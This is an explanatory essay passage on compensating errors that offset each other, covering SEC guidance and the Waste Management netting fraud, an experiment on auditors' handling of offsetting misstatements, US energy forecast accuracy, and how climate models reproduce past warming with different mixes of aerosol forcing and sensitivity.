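Errors can also offset each other across years. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that records $20 too much expense every year and adds the same $20 to its liabilities. After five years, it shows a liability of $100 that it does not owe. Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways. The "rollover" method counts only the error that arose in the current year's income statement, which is $20 in year five. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole error on the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100.

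With the rollover method alone, a company can dismiss $20 as immaterial every year while the false liability keeps growing. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had let such amounts grow until removing them would distort a year's profit, and had then concluded that they should leave them in place permanently. The iron curtain method can miss errors in a year's expenses. If the company removes the full $100 in year five, the balance sheet is right and the method shows no error, but that year's expenses are $80 too low because they include corrections for the four earlier years. Total expenses over the five years are correct even though every year's figure is wrong.

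The staff told companies to measure the error by both methods and to correct the accounts if either figure is material. If correcting the whole error in the current year would distort that year's profit, the company must also correct the earlier years.

Their other example shows how a single repair can go wrong in a company's books. At the end of last year, the company recorded $110 of revenue that belonged to this year. At the end of this year, it recorded $50 that belongs to next year. The first error lowers this year's revenue by $110 and the second raises it by $50, so revenue is $60 too low. The amount that customers owe at the end of this year is $50 too high.

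| What the company corrects | This year's revenue | Owed by customers at year end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 too low | 50 too high |
| Only this year's revenue | Correct | 110 too high |
| Only the amount owed by customers | 110 too low | Correct |
| Both, by also correcting last year | Correct | Correct |

Under double entry, adding $60 to revenue also adds $60 to what customers owe, and removing $50 from what customers owe also removes $50 from revenue, so no single entry within this year can correct both errors. The company has to move the $110 from last year's revenue to this year's, and then remove the $50 from what customers owe.

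If last year's error was immaterial to that year's accounts, the company can correct it the next time it publishes those figures, without reissuing the old report. Accountants call this a "little r" restatement, and call the kind that follows a material error a "Big R" restatement. Munter reports that "little r" restatements rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Some observers attribute this rise to better audits and controls, and the total number of restatements did fall every year from 2013 to 2020. But Munter's staff had seen analyses that seemed biased towards finding past errors immaterial, so the figures alone do not show that accounts have improved.

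### Waste Management: offsetting on purpose

Managers can also create an offset deliberately. According to the complaint summarised in the SEC's *James E. Koenig*, Waste Management, an American rubbish-collection company, overstated its profits by $1.7 billion in a fraud that ran from 1992 into 1997. Koenig was its chief financial officer. The company mainly postponed expenses, for example by assuming that its trucks would last longer and resell for more than was realistic. This kept profits up at the time but left inflated values on the balance sheet, which the company would eventually have to write off.

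The managers eliminated some of these amounts through what they called "netting". When the company made a one-time gain by selling or exchanging assets, they used it to cancel unrelated operating expenses and misstatements from earlier years instead of reporting it separately. According to the SEC, they erased about $490 million this way.

A simplified example shows the appeal of netting. Suppose a company's books overvalue its trucks by $30 million, and the company gains $30 million by selling a business. In honest accounts, investors would see a one-time gain of $30 million and learn that earlier profits had been $30 million too high. Netting the gain against the error hides both facts from them. It also corrects the value of the trucks and the total profit over the years, so the balance sheet no longer contains evidence of the old error. The SEC argued that, by netting, the managers had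 in effect admitted that their earlier accounting was wrong.

This resembles tuning, except that the managers chose the target they were matching. According to the SEC's complaint, they set earnings targets each year, compared actual results with the targets every quarter, and made most of their false adjustments at head office. They also used "geography" entries, which moved tens of millions of dollars from one line of the income statement to another without changing total profit. The SEC quotes Koenig as saying that the purpose of these entries was to "make the financials look the way we want to show them."

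The company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about the netting and warned management that failing to disclose it could cause trouble with the SEC, but the netting continued and Andersen kept approving the accounts. According to the SEC's *Robert G. Kutsenda, CPA*, the Andersen partner whom the audit team consulted about the 1995 accounts decided that the firm could approve them without qualification, despite the netting. Waste Management restated its accounts in February 1998, and the SEC's *Dean L. Buntrock, Phillip B. Rooney, James E. Koenig, Thomas C. Hau* describes the restatement as the largest in history at that time. Andersen agreed to pay $7 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing, CNN Money's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) reported. A court later barred Koenig permanently from running a public company and ordered him to pay more than $4 million.

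Messier and Schmidt (2018), in *Offsetting Misstatements*, searched the SEC's website and found several more cases of companies hiding fraudulent transactions by offsetting or netting, including Centerpulse, McAfee and Verint Systems.

### What auditors do when misstatements offset

Messier and Schmidt also ran the first experiment on how auditors handle two misstatements that offset each other. Their participants were 143 qualified German auditors with an average of 14.5 years' experience, including 36 partners. Each read a case about an invented company with earnings before interest and tax of €8.04 million, and answered as the partner in charge of its audit. Overall materiality, the threshold for the accounts as a whole, was €400,000, and performance materiality, a lower threshold for individual accounts, was €200,000.

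The audit team had found two errors. The company had undervalued an office building by €704,000 because it ignored rising rents, and it had overvalued another item by €824,000. Each error was far above overall materiality, but together they overstated earnings by only €120,000. Both involved estimates, which gave the auditors some room for argument.

The researchers varied two things. For about half the auditors, the overvalued item was another building, so both errors were in the same account. For the others it was an overdue customer debt, which belongs to a different account. The researchers also divided the auditors among three situations:

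- No pressure: the client was of middling importance, its managers were happy to make corrections, and their bonuses did not depend on the year's earnings.
- Pressure with a small net error: the client was one of the audit firm's largest, and its managers objected to correcting "minor issues". They would lose a bonus if earnings fell below €8 million, and full correction would leave earnings 1% short.
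- Pressure with a larger net error: this was the same, except that the two errors were €524,000 and €904,000. The net error was therefore €380,000, and full correction would leave earnings 4.25% short.

| Where the errors were | Situation | Auditors | Required full correction | Denied the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same account | No pressure | 25 | 68.0% | – |
| Same account | Pressure, small net error | 25 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
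| Same account | Pressure, larger net error | 23 | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| Different accounts | No pressure | 23 | 95.7% | – |
| Different accounts | Pressure, small net error | 23 | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Different accounts | Pressure, larger net error | 24 | 75.0% | 91.7% |

(An auditor could accept less than full correction and still leave earnings below €8 million, which is why the last column is sometimes higher than the one before it.)

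Most auditors in every group insisted on correcting both errors in full. When the errors were in the same account, about a third did not, whether or not the client objected, which is consistent with a standard that says offsetting there "may be appropriate". When the errors were in different accounts, nearly all insisted on full correction if the client did not object, but only about three quarters did if the client objected. Ignorance of the standard probably does not explain this difference, because the auditors rated offsetting between different accounts at 7.4 on average, against 4.4 for offsetting within one account, on a scale from 1 (fully consistent with the standard) to 9 (fully inconsistent).

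Messier and Schmidt attribute the drop to motivated reasoning, in which people who want a particular conclusion look for an acceptable justification. An ambiguous standard makes that justification easier to find. The drop is more striking because the cases with pressure, unlike the others, had a bonus at stake, which is a recognised reason to treat a small misstatement as material. But the numbers are small, since the fall from 95.7% to 73.9% is from 22 auditors out of 23 to 17 out of 23. The p-value of 0.025 also comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the direction the researchers predicted.

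When the client applied pressure, auditors were also more likely to deny the bonus if the net error was larger. The share who denied it rose from 78.3% to 91.7% when the errors were in different accounts, and from 68.0% to 73.9% when they were in a single account. The net error thus influenced the auditors even where they knew it should not excuse the individual errors.

Without pressure, each extra year of experience raised the odds of requiring full correction by 18%, but with pressure and a small net error, each extra year lowered the odds by 15%. Over ten years, this would multiply the odds by about five in the first case and divide them by about five in the second. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, and they suggest that experience makes auditors better at reaching the conclusion they want. Partners also yielded to pressure more often than their juniors. When the errors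 were in different accounts and the client applied pressure, 61.5% of partners denied the bonus, compared with 94.1% of the other auditors.

The main experiment combined two kinds of pressure, a large client and an insistent one. Messier and Schmidt therefore tested 31 more auditors on a version in which the managers objected but nothing was said about the client's importance. Of the auditors with both errors in one account, 80% required full correction, as did 81% of those with errors in different accounts. The researchers conclude that the main result holds, but the support is weaker than this suggests, because they compared the new auditors with the original no-pressure group instead of recruiting a new one, and because the effect of pressure for errors in different accounts had a one-tailed p-value of 0.060. The harmful effect of experience fell from 15% a year to 2%.

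Messier and Schmidt also cite archival studies of real audits (Keune and Johnstone 2015; Paape and van Buuren 2012; Ruhnke and Schmidt 2017), which suggest that auditors are more lenient about misstatements that offset, even when some are individually material and affect different accounts. Auditors in those cases may have had other reasons for leniency. The experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning auditors to versions, but its client was fictional and no fees were at risk.

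### Is netting ever justified?

The case for netting is strongest when the errors are within one account. If a balance sheet gives a single figure for all of a company's buildings, readers never see their individual values. In Messier and Schmidt's case, that figure is €120,000 too high, which is 1.5% of earnings, and readers would learn nothing more if the two valuations were corrected separately. Valuations are also uncertain, so arguing over each one can be pointless when the total is about right. Cost is another argument for netting. Harold Williams, who chaired the SEC in 1981, said of internal controls that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds."

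Some practitioners went further, telling Messier and Schmidt that an account can stay uncorrected if its error exceeds performance materiality but is below overall materiality, because the financial statements as a whole are then not materially wrong. Others said that if one account is materially wrong, so are the financial statements as a whole. The standards do not clearly settle which view is right.

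Netting is risky even within one account, because the offset may not last. If the company in the experiment leaves both buildings uncorrected, the offset will end when it sells either one. If it sells the overvalued building next year at its true value, it will report a loss of €824,000, more than twice overall materiality, and the other building will still be undervalued on the books. Two large errors in one account also suggest that the company values its buildings badly, so the auditor may have missed other errors. And if managers may choose which errors to correct, they can keep the ones that produce the profit they want.

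Netting is therefore a defensible way to decide whether one published figure misleads its readers today. But an auditor also needs to know whether the company's valuations are sound and what next year's accounts will look like, and netting is little help with either. The existing rule is stricter between accounts than within them, which fits what readers can see, but its phrase "may be appropriate" leaves much to the judgment of an auditor whose client is applying pressure.

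Messier and Schmidt ask for more guidance on what auditors should consider before they accept an offset, rather than a rigid ban. They also want clearer treatment of errors that fall between the two materiality thresholds. The IAASB (2026) is consulting until 15 December on broader changes to how auditors assess risks and evaluate evidence. The revision of its materiality standard, ISA 320, will be a more direct opportunity to address these requests. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules that revision to begin in 2027, with a final standard in 2029.

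## US energy forecasts: an accurate total built from inaccurate parts

Nobody can check a forecast until the year it describes has passed, but US energy forecasts go back far enough to be checked. Since 1982 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, has published the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which projects the country's energy use for years ahead. For the first two decades its totals were accurate, even though the figures behind them were often inaccurate.

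A country's energy use equals its gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by its energy intensity, which is the energy used per dollar of GDP. GDP is the value of everything the economy produces in a year. If a forecast puts GDP 15% too high and energy intensity 15% too low, its projected energy use is 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.9775 times the true figure, or only 2.25% too low.

### How O'Neill and Desai measured the errors

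O'Neill and Desai compared the main projection in each edition from 1982 to 2002 with what actually happened. They call the gap between projected and actual energy use the visible error, because it is the one that users of the forecast see. They split it into three parts:

- Baseline error: the mistake in EIA's estimate for the year from which the projection starts.
- Trend error: the gap between the projection, after removing the baseline error, and a straight line fitted to actual energy use over the whole period.
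- Variability: the gap between actual use in a given year and that line, caused by things like the weather, which EIA's models do not try to predict.

The visible error is the baseline error plus the trend error, minus variability. Suppose the forecast is 93 units, actual use is 95, the line stands at 96, and the starting estimate was 1 too high. The baseline error is +1, the trend error is 93 − 1 − 96 = −4, and variability is 95 − 96 = −1. Together they give 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, which is the visible error. (O'Neill and Desai could not rerun EIA's old models with corrected data, so they assumed that a baseline error stays the same size throughout a projection.)

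They also split the visible error into errors in output and errors in intensity, and averaged each kind of error across editions in two ways. The mean percentage error keeps the plus and minus signs, so it shows whether forecasts lean high or low. The mean absolute percentage error ignores the signs, so it shows how far off a typical forecast is. Two invented forecasts show why the choice matters:

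| | Output | Intensity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | +15% | −15% | −2.25% |
| Forecast B | −15% | +15% | −2.25% |
| Mean percentage error | 0% | 0% | −2.25% |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |

The zeros in the third row come from averaging two forecasts that were each wrong about both output and intensity. The mean percentage error can therefore be small even when every forecast was badly wrong. The errors in the last column are small because the output and intensity errors offset each other within each forecast, so either forecast gave a good total. Compensating errors of this kind produce a small mean absolute error in the total and large ones in the components.

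O'Neill and Desai found that the mean absolute error in total energy use was about 2% for forecasts up to nine years ahead and 3 to 4% at ten to thirteen years. The errors in output and intensity were each about 3 to 7% up to nine years ahead and 10 to 20% beyond ten. At fourteen and fifteen years the total was 8 to 10% off, but only one edition reached that far. Variability accounted for about one percentage point of the error in the total, so even a perfect model of the trend would have missed by roughly 1%.

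### Offsets from arithmetic and offsets from the model

In forecasts less than seven years ahead, EIA generally put GDP too low and energy intensity (energy use divided by GDP) too high. Most of this error came from the starting data. Government statisticians periodically revise GDP for past years, and as EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* (2005) explains, a forecaster cannot anticipate revisions that add to it, so the forecast starts from a GDP figure that is too low. If that figure is 5% too low and energy use is right, intensity must be 5.3% too high. The two errors cancel because of how intensity is defined.

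At longer horizons the errors reversed, and the forecasts overestimated GDP and underestimated energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. The arithmetic of the starting year does not explain this. EIA's model calculated future energy use partly from projected GDP, so overestimating GDP should have raised the total. The total stayed accurate only because underestimating intensity lowered it.

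EIA took its initial GDP forecasts from an outside firm, and O'Neill and Desai suspect that these forecasts were the main source of the error in output. They suggest that the error in intensity may have come from underestimating how strongly energy use responds to rising incomes, from misjudging energy prices or people's response to them, or from assuming too much progress in efficiency. They did not test these explanations.

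Part of the long-range offset may still have been automatic, and O'Neill and Desai acknowledge that the two errors are not entirely independent. If energy use grows only half as fast as output, a GDP forecast that is 15% too high raises projected energy use by only about 7%, which makes projected intensity about 7% too low even if the model is otherwise perfect. But this effect alone would leave the total too high, so it cannot explain totals that were, if anything, slightly too low.

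O'Neill and Desai warned that improving only one of the two components would make forecasts of the total worse. In the example at the start of this section, correcting output alone leaves the total 15% too low, and correcting intensity alone leaves it 15% too high. If energy use changes by only half the percentage that output does, correcting the GDP forecast would also raise projected intensity somewhat, and the total would be about 9% too low instead of 15%, which is still four times the original error.

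The component forecasts did not become more accurate over the period, even after EIA adopted a more detailed model in 1994. O'Neill and Desai quote Hans Landsberg, who had found the same problem in 1985 when he reviewed an energy projection he had helped to make in 1963. Where the projection had been accurate, large errors in its components had almost always offset each other. "Nor can you bank on offsetting errors," he wrote, because errors can also compound.

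### Errors in separate sectors

Total energy use is also the sum of energy used by homes, businesses, industry and transport, and the forecast errors for these sectors cancelled too. In *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, Winebrake and Sakva (2006) examined five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998. The mean percentage error was 0.1% for total energy use, but +5.9% for industry and −4.5% for transport.

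These means keep the signs of the errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The mean error for the total could be as small as 0.1% even if the forecasts were 10% too high in half the editions and 10% too low in the rest. O'Neill and Desai found a mean absolute error of about 2% at the same horizon, so the errors in the total were much smaller than that on average. For industry and transport, the signed means may understate the average size of the errors, because a mean absolute error can never be smaller than the size of the signed mean. Industry forecasts were therefore off by at least 5.9% on average.

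Individual fuels were also hard to forecast. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* reports errors of up to 7% a year for particular fuels and sectors, often in the same direction year after year. Forecasts of the natural gas burned by electric utilities were among those with a significant bias over the whole five-year horizon.

### Whether the cancellation lasted

EIA has reviewed its own forecasts since 1996. It added energy intensity to these reviews in 2003 because public interest in it had grown along with debates about carbon dioxide and energy security (Sánchez, *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, 2003). In that year's review, the mean absolute error was 2.1% for total energy use, 6.7% for GDP and 5.8% for intensity, so the total was still more accurate than its parts.

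Later reviews cover only editions from 1994 onwards. They include EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018), *Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) Retrospective Review* (2020) and *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022).

| Review | Editions covered | Mean absolute error, total | Mean absolute error, intensity | Share of intensity forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez, 2003 | 1982–2003 | 2.1% | 5.8% | – |
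| EIA, 2005 | 1982–2004 | 2.1% | 5.7% | – |
| EIA, 2018 | 1994–2018 | 8.2% | 9.1% | 84.4% |
| EIA, 2020 | 1994–2020 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 97.7% |
| EIA, 2022 | 1994–2022 | 9.2% | 11.7% | 96.2% |

The total went from being much more accurate than intensity to being nearly as inaccurate. Some of this change is an artefact of the later reviews including more long-range forecasts, which are harder to get right. Changes in the historical data also contributed. Two more years of forecasts alone could not have raised the last column from 84.4% to 97.7%, since that would have required almost seven times as many forecasts as before.

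Comparing forecasts that look equally far ahead removes the first problem. EIA's 2022 tables allow this for the 19 editions from 1994 to 2012. For the year ten years after the first one shown in each edition, the forecast total was off by an average of 10.7%, roughly three times the error O'Neill and Desai found for forecasts looking about as far ahead. The totals in the 1994 to 1996 editions were within 2%, but those in the 2000 to 2008 editions were between 11% and 23% too high.

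Two editions, each checked eleven years after its first year, show what changed. EIA reports GDP errors as growth rates, so the output figures below are calculated from the errors in the total and in intensity.

| | 1994 edition, for 2004 | 2005 edition, for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | −0.1% | +20.9% |
| Output | about −20% | about +12% |
| Energy intensity | +24.1% | +7.8% |
| Homes | −8.3% | +17.8% |
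| Businesses | −12.4% | +19.6% |
| Industry | +8.4% | +15.4% |
| Transport | −1.0% | +24.3% |

(The sector figures leave out the energy lost in generating and delivering electricity.)

The 1994 edition's total was almost exactly right, while the 2005 edition's was a fifth too high, even though the 1994 edition had less accurate figures for output and intensity. The 1994 edition's sector errors also cancelled, because industry used 2.2 quadrillion British thermal units less than projected and the other three sectors together used 2.2 quadrillion more. Added together without regard to sign, these errors came to 4.4 quadrillion, about 6% of what the four sectors used. Every component in the 2005 edition was too high, so its errors did not cancel.

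The 1994 edition also underestimated output and overestimated intensity, the opposite of the long-range pattern that O'Neill and Desai described. About half of its intensity error was already present in 1993, its first year, which suggests a harmless effect of revisions to GDP figures. The rest arose because the economy grew by about 3.4% a year instead of the projected 2.5%. EIA's editions from 1985 to 1990 had overestimated growth in the 1990s, while those from 1991 onwards underestimated it.

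By 2005 the errors in growth and energy intensity no longer had opposite signs. EIA's main projection assumes that current laws stay in force, and new laws have generally reduced energy intensity, so it tends to overestimate intensity. Underestimates of growth can offset this error, but overestimates add to it, and overestimates became more common. In EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of editions up to 2011, 40.4% of the growth forecasts were too high, compared with 61.1% in the 2022 review.

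The newest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), finds that projections across editions were higher than actual energy use, which stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s. EIA attributes this to later efficiency rules, slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and a shift towards activities that need less energy. Three later editions (2009, 2010 and 2012) did better. Their ten-year projections were within 4% of actual total energy use and within 3% of actual energy intensity, so the accuracy of their totals depended much less on errors in output and intensity cancelling out.

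EIA could reply that many of these gaps are not faults, because it projects what would happen under stated assumptions and does not try to predict new laws. In its 2026 outlook, EIA renamed the main projection the "Counterfactual Baseline" and said readers should not regard it as the most likely case. The defence is fair where a later law caused the gap, but it does not apply to growth forecasts that were too high.

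### Who could rely on the total

In the 1980s and 1990s, the forecasts were good enough for anyone who needed only a rough figure for total US energy use. An error of 2 to 4% was small for that purpose, and its origin did not matter. A company deciding whether to build a refinery or a gas-fired power station needed figures for particular sectors and fuels, which were less reliable.

Climate policy depended on intensity itself, because in 2002 the Bush administration set a goal of cutting carbon emissions per dollar of GDP by 18% in ten years. Suppose emissions per dollar stood at 100 and would have fallen to 90 without any new policy. A forecast that was 15% too low would have put them at 76.5, below the goal of 82, and the government would have concluded that it needed to do nothing, when it actually needed to cut emissions by a further 9% or so. The 2002 edition's forecast of energy intensity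 in 2012 was in fact 13.4% too high. About half of that error was already present in the edition's first year, and the rest would have made the goal look harder to reach than it was.

People who needed only the total could also go wrong if they used its past accuracy to judge how far to trust the next forecast. In 2003, O'Neill and Desai cautioned against assuming that a ten-year forecast would again be within a few percent, because the errors in output and intensity might stop offsetting each other. The 2005 edition's forecast for 2014 was 18.6% too high.

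## Climate models: matching past warming with different combinations of causes

Estimates of global warming multiply two uncertain numbers, as the energy forecasts did with economic output and energy intensity. Here the numbers are how hard human activity has pushed the climate and how much the climate warms for a given push. Past warming is fairly well known, at about 0.8°C by 2005, but the two factors are known only roughly. A climate model can therefore reproduce past warming with one factor too high and the other too low, and still predict future warming incorrectly.

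### Forcing, sensitivity and aerosols

Radiative forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²), that something like added carbon dioxide causes before the planet warms in response. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming for each W/m² of forcing. Scientists usually give it as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which has a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², so a sensitivity of 0.8 K per W/m² is about 3 K per doubling.

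Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing. Aerosols, tiny particles in the air, mostly have a negative one because they reflect sunlight and make clouds more reflective. They come largely from burning fuel and stay in the air for only about a week, while the main greenhouse gases last for decades to centuries.

In *Why Hasn’t Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?*, Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues (2010) compared observed warming with the warming expected from long-lived greenhouse gases. These gases had a forcing of about 2.6 W/m² by 2005. With the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s best estimate of sensitivity, 3 K per doubling of CO₂, they should eventually cause 2.1 K of warming, far more than the observed 0.8 K. Natural variation and the slow warming of the oceans could explain only a minor part of the gap, so the rest had to come from aerosol cooling, a lower sensitivity,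 or both.

The calculation uses the equation

$$\Delta T = S\,(F - N)$$

where ΔT is the warming so far, S is the sensitivity, F is the total forcing, and N is the heat that the planet, mainly the ocean, is still taking up. With the IPCC's best estimate of total forcing, 1.72 W/m², and a heat uptake of 0.37 W/m², S comes to 0.59, or 2.2 K per doubling. But the total includes an aerosol forcing of −1.2 W/m², which could have been anywhere from −0.6 to −2.4. The weak end of that range implies a sensitivity of about 1.5 K per doubling, and the strong end implies nearly 20 K. Past warming alone therefore says very little about sensitivity unless the aerosol forcing is known.

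### Two models with the same past

The table uses two invented models to show how this affects predictions. It leaves out the delay in warming caused by the ocean, and its last row adds 3 W/m² of forcing to each model.

| | Low-sensitivity model | High-sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing (W/m²) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Total forcing (W/m²) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
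| Sensitivity (K per W/m²) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Warming so far (K) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Warming after 3 W/m² more (K) | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Aerosols really do hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases, so that offset is not an error. A model has compensating errors when it has the wrong amount of aerosol cooling and a wrong sensitivity that makes up for it. Suppose the high-sensitivity model is right. The low-sensitivity model then has both errors, and it underestimates future warming by 0.9 K. Correcting only its sensitivity would raise its past warming to 1.28 K, and correcting only its aerosols would lower it to 0.5 K, so either correction alone would worsen its match to past warming.

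On this assumption, the high-sensitivity model has no errors. If models disagree about the causes of past warming, at least one must be wrong, but not every one has to contain compensating errors.

### Kiehl's result and the charge of circularity

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared a wide range of climate models and found that their total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two. Much of this difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. Models with a higher sensitivity tended to have a lower forcing. Despite these differences, all the models simulated the twentieth century's warming of 0.5 to 0.7 K to within 25%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling.

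Schwartz and several of the same colleagues concluded in *Reply to “Comments on ‘Why Hasn’t Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?’”* (2012) that the agreement clearly came from "advertent or inadvertent selectivity" by some modelling groups in their choice of aerosol forcing. If a group picks an aerosol forcing that gives the right past warming, the match no longer tests the model, and using it to infer the strength of the aerosol forcing would be circular.

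Reto Knutti and Gian-Kasper Plattner had objected to Schwartz and colleagues that there is no discrepancy between predicted and observed warming once all the forcings and their uncertainties are included. Schwartz and colleagues answered that this was the false confidence they wanted to prevent. The two claims are compatible, because the observations did not contradict the models, but the effect of aerosols was so uncertain that the observations could hardly have contradicted them.

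The stakes were high, because the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit depends on sensitivity. Schwartz and colleagues estimated how long emissions could continue at their current rate without pushing warming past 2 K, leaving out aerosols because they disappear so quickly. With a sensitivity of 2 K per doubling, the answer was 36 years. With 4.5 K, the world had already gone over the limit by 33 years' worth of emissions. (Knutti and Plattner argued that the method was too pessimistic, since oceans and plants would absorb some of the carbon dioxide once emissions stopped. For a sensitivity of 3 K, they calculated a warming of 1.6 K instead of 2.1 K.)

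### What past warming reveals about a model

In *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, Crook and Forster (2011) divided the warming in each of 11 models from 1900 to 1999 into three parts: the direct effect of the forcing, the effect of feedbacks, and the effect of heat storage and transport. Feedbacks are changes, such as melting ice, that amplify or dampen the warming, and differences in them make some models more sensitive than others. Crook and Forster measured the feedbacks in runs where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, because the forcing in those runs is known fairly accurately. They then applied the same feedbacks to the twentieth century to calculate the forcing each model must have had.

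Two versions of a NASA model, GISS ER and GISS EH, show how the parts can differ when the totals do not:

| | GISS ER | GISS EH |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing (K) | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Feedbacks (K) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Heat storage and transport (K) | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Total warming (K) | 0.49 | 0.51 |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

How well each of the 11 models reproduced twentieth-century warming was unrelated to how much warming it projected for the twenty-first. Differences in aerosol forcing had made the models' past temperatures more alike, but as the aerosols declined, those differences made the projections diverge. Crook and Forster concluded that a good match mainly showed how well a model had been fitted to the observations with the forcings it happened to include. Giving more weight to models that matched past warming better would therefore not improve the projections.

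They also compared warming in the Arctic with warming in the tropics, a contrast that is harder for a model to get right by accident. Five of the 11 models did badly. Three warmed the tropics too much relative to the Arctic because their forcing was in the wrong places, and two had the opposite problem. All five had simulated a plausible global trend. Only one of the 11 models fell outside the expected global range, and it was not one of these five.

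Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, had already confirmed Kiehl's finding in CMIP3, a newer set of models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. The correlation between sensitivity and forcing in this set was about −0.5, which Knutti thought unlikely to arise by chance. But using a simpler model, he found that a correlation of this strength narrowed the spread of simulated past warming by only about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 would have narrowed it by more than half.

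Knutti did not find the correlation between sensitivity and forcing worrying. Developers know how much the planet has warmed, so in his view the match was never an independent check. He proposed treating past warming as one of the observations used to build the models. Sensitivity and forcing must then be correlated, because only certain combinations reproduce that warming. This is a good answer to the charge that the models are useless, but he concedes that it would be circular to confirm a model with the same temperature record used to build it.

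Only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included a further effect of aerosols on clouds. Using a simpler model, Knutti found that adding 0.5 W/m² of the missing cooling was enough to spoil the match with past warming, and that adding 1 W/m² would cut the simulated warming to about half of what was observed. To restore the match after the smaller change, the average climate sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2 K, to 5.2 K per doubling of CO2. Knutti thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect was small, but he accepted that if it was large, the existing agreement with past warming was partly spurious.

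### Did the correlation persist?

If modelling groups were adjusting aerosols to fit the temperature record, the correlation between forcing and sensitivity should have continued in later models. Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, repeated Kiehl's analysis on the next generation of models, CMIP5. The table gives the share of the variation in forcing explained by differences in sensitivity.

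| Models | Share |
|---|---|
| Kiehl's older models | 50% |
| CMIP3 | 24% |
| CMIP5, all models | 19% (not statistically significant) |
| CMIP5, only models that match observed warming | 74% |

Forster and colleagues saw no sign that groups were adjusting their aerosols to get the right trend. The models' warming by the early 2000s ranged from 0.3 K to 1.8 K, a much wider range than one would expect if the groups had all been aiming for the same value. *Why does aerosol forcing control historical global-mean surface temperature change*, a study of 14 CMIP5 models, supports this. Aerosol forcing in those models ranged from −0.35 to −1.60 W/m² and was strongly correlated (above 0.9) with the past warming they simulated, so differences in aerosols mostly changed the result instead of being cancelled by other differences between the models.

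The last row of the table is not necessarily evidence of tuning. When someone rolls two dice many times, the two numbers are unrelated. Among the rolls that add up to 7, however, a high number on one die always goes with a low number on the other. In the same way, models that match past warming will show a trade-off between sensitivity and forcing even if nobody arranged it. The fact that needed explaining in Kiehl's set was that nearly all the models matched past warming.

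The pattern changed again in CMIP6, the generation after CMIP5. Models in which clouds amplified warming more strongly also tended to have stronger aerosol cooling through clouds, especially if they matched the temperature record. Possible reasons include tuning and a physical link between the two cloud processes. However, *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* reports that forcing and the feedback from clouds reflecting sunlight tended to offset each other in CMIP5 but weakly reinforced each other in CMIP6, which helps explain why the newer models' sensitivities vary more.

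### Why the case for human-caused warming does not rest on the match

Scientists who attribute warming to human activity do not rely on a model's global average. They use the pattern of warming across regions and decades. A model supplies one pattern for greenhouse gases and another for aerosols, and the researchers look for the multipliers that make the patterns fit the observations best:

$$\text{observed warming} = \beta_g \times \text{greenhouse pattern} + \beta_a \times \text{aerosol pattern} + \text{natural variation}$$

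If a model is twice as sensitive to greenhouse gases as the real climate, its greenhouse pattern is twice as strong as it should be, and the best multiplier is 0.5. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that errors in the size of a forcing or a response should therefore not affect detecting a cause, as long as the large-scale pattern is right. Knutti adds that natural causes do not fit the observed pattern even when their effects are scaled up.

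The two invented models show how the geographic pattern of warming can distinguish between causes when the global average cannot. For simplicity, this example assumes that greenhouse gases warm both hemispheres equally and that 60% of the aerosol cooling occurs in the north, where most of the pollution is.

| Warming so far | Low-sensitivity model | High-sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere (K) | 0.70 | 0.54 |
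| Southern Hemisphere (K) | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Global average (K) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The difference between the hemispheres provides a second equation, which is enough to solve for the two unknowns. *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 10,000 runs of a simple climate model, in which aerosols were harder to detect than carbon dioxide because their effect was weaker, but the difference between the hemispheres made them detectable. When researchers applied this test to the CMIP6 models, those with weaker aerosol cooling and lower sensitivity matched the observed difference better.

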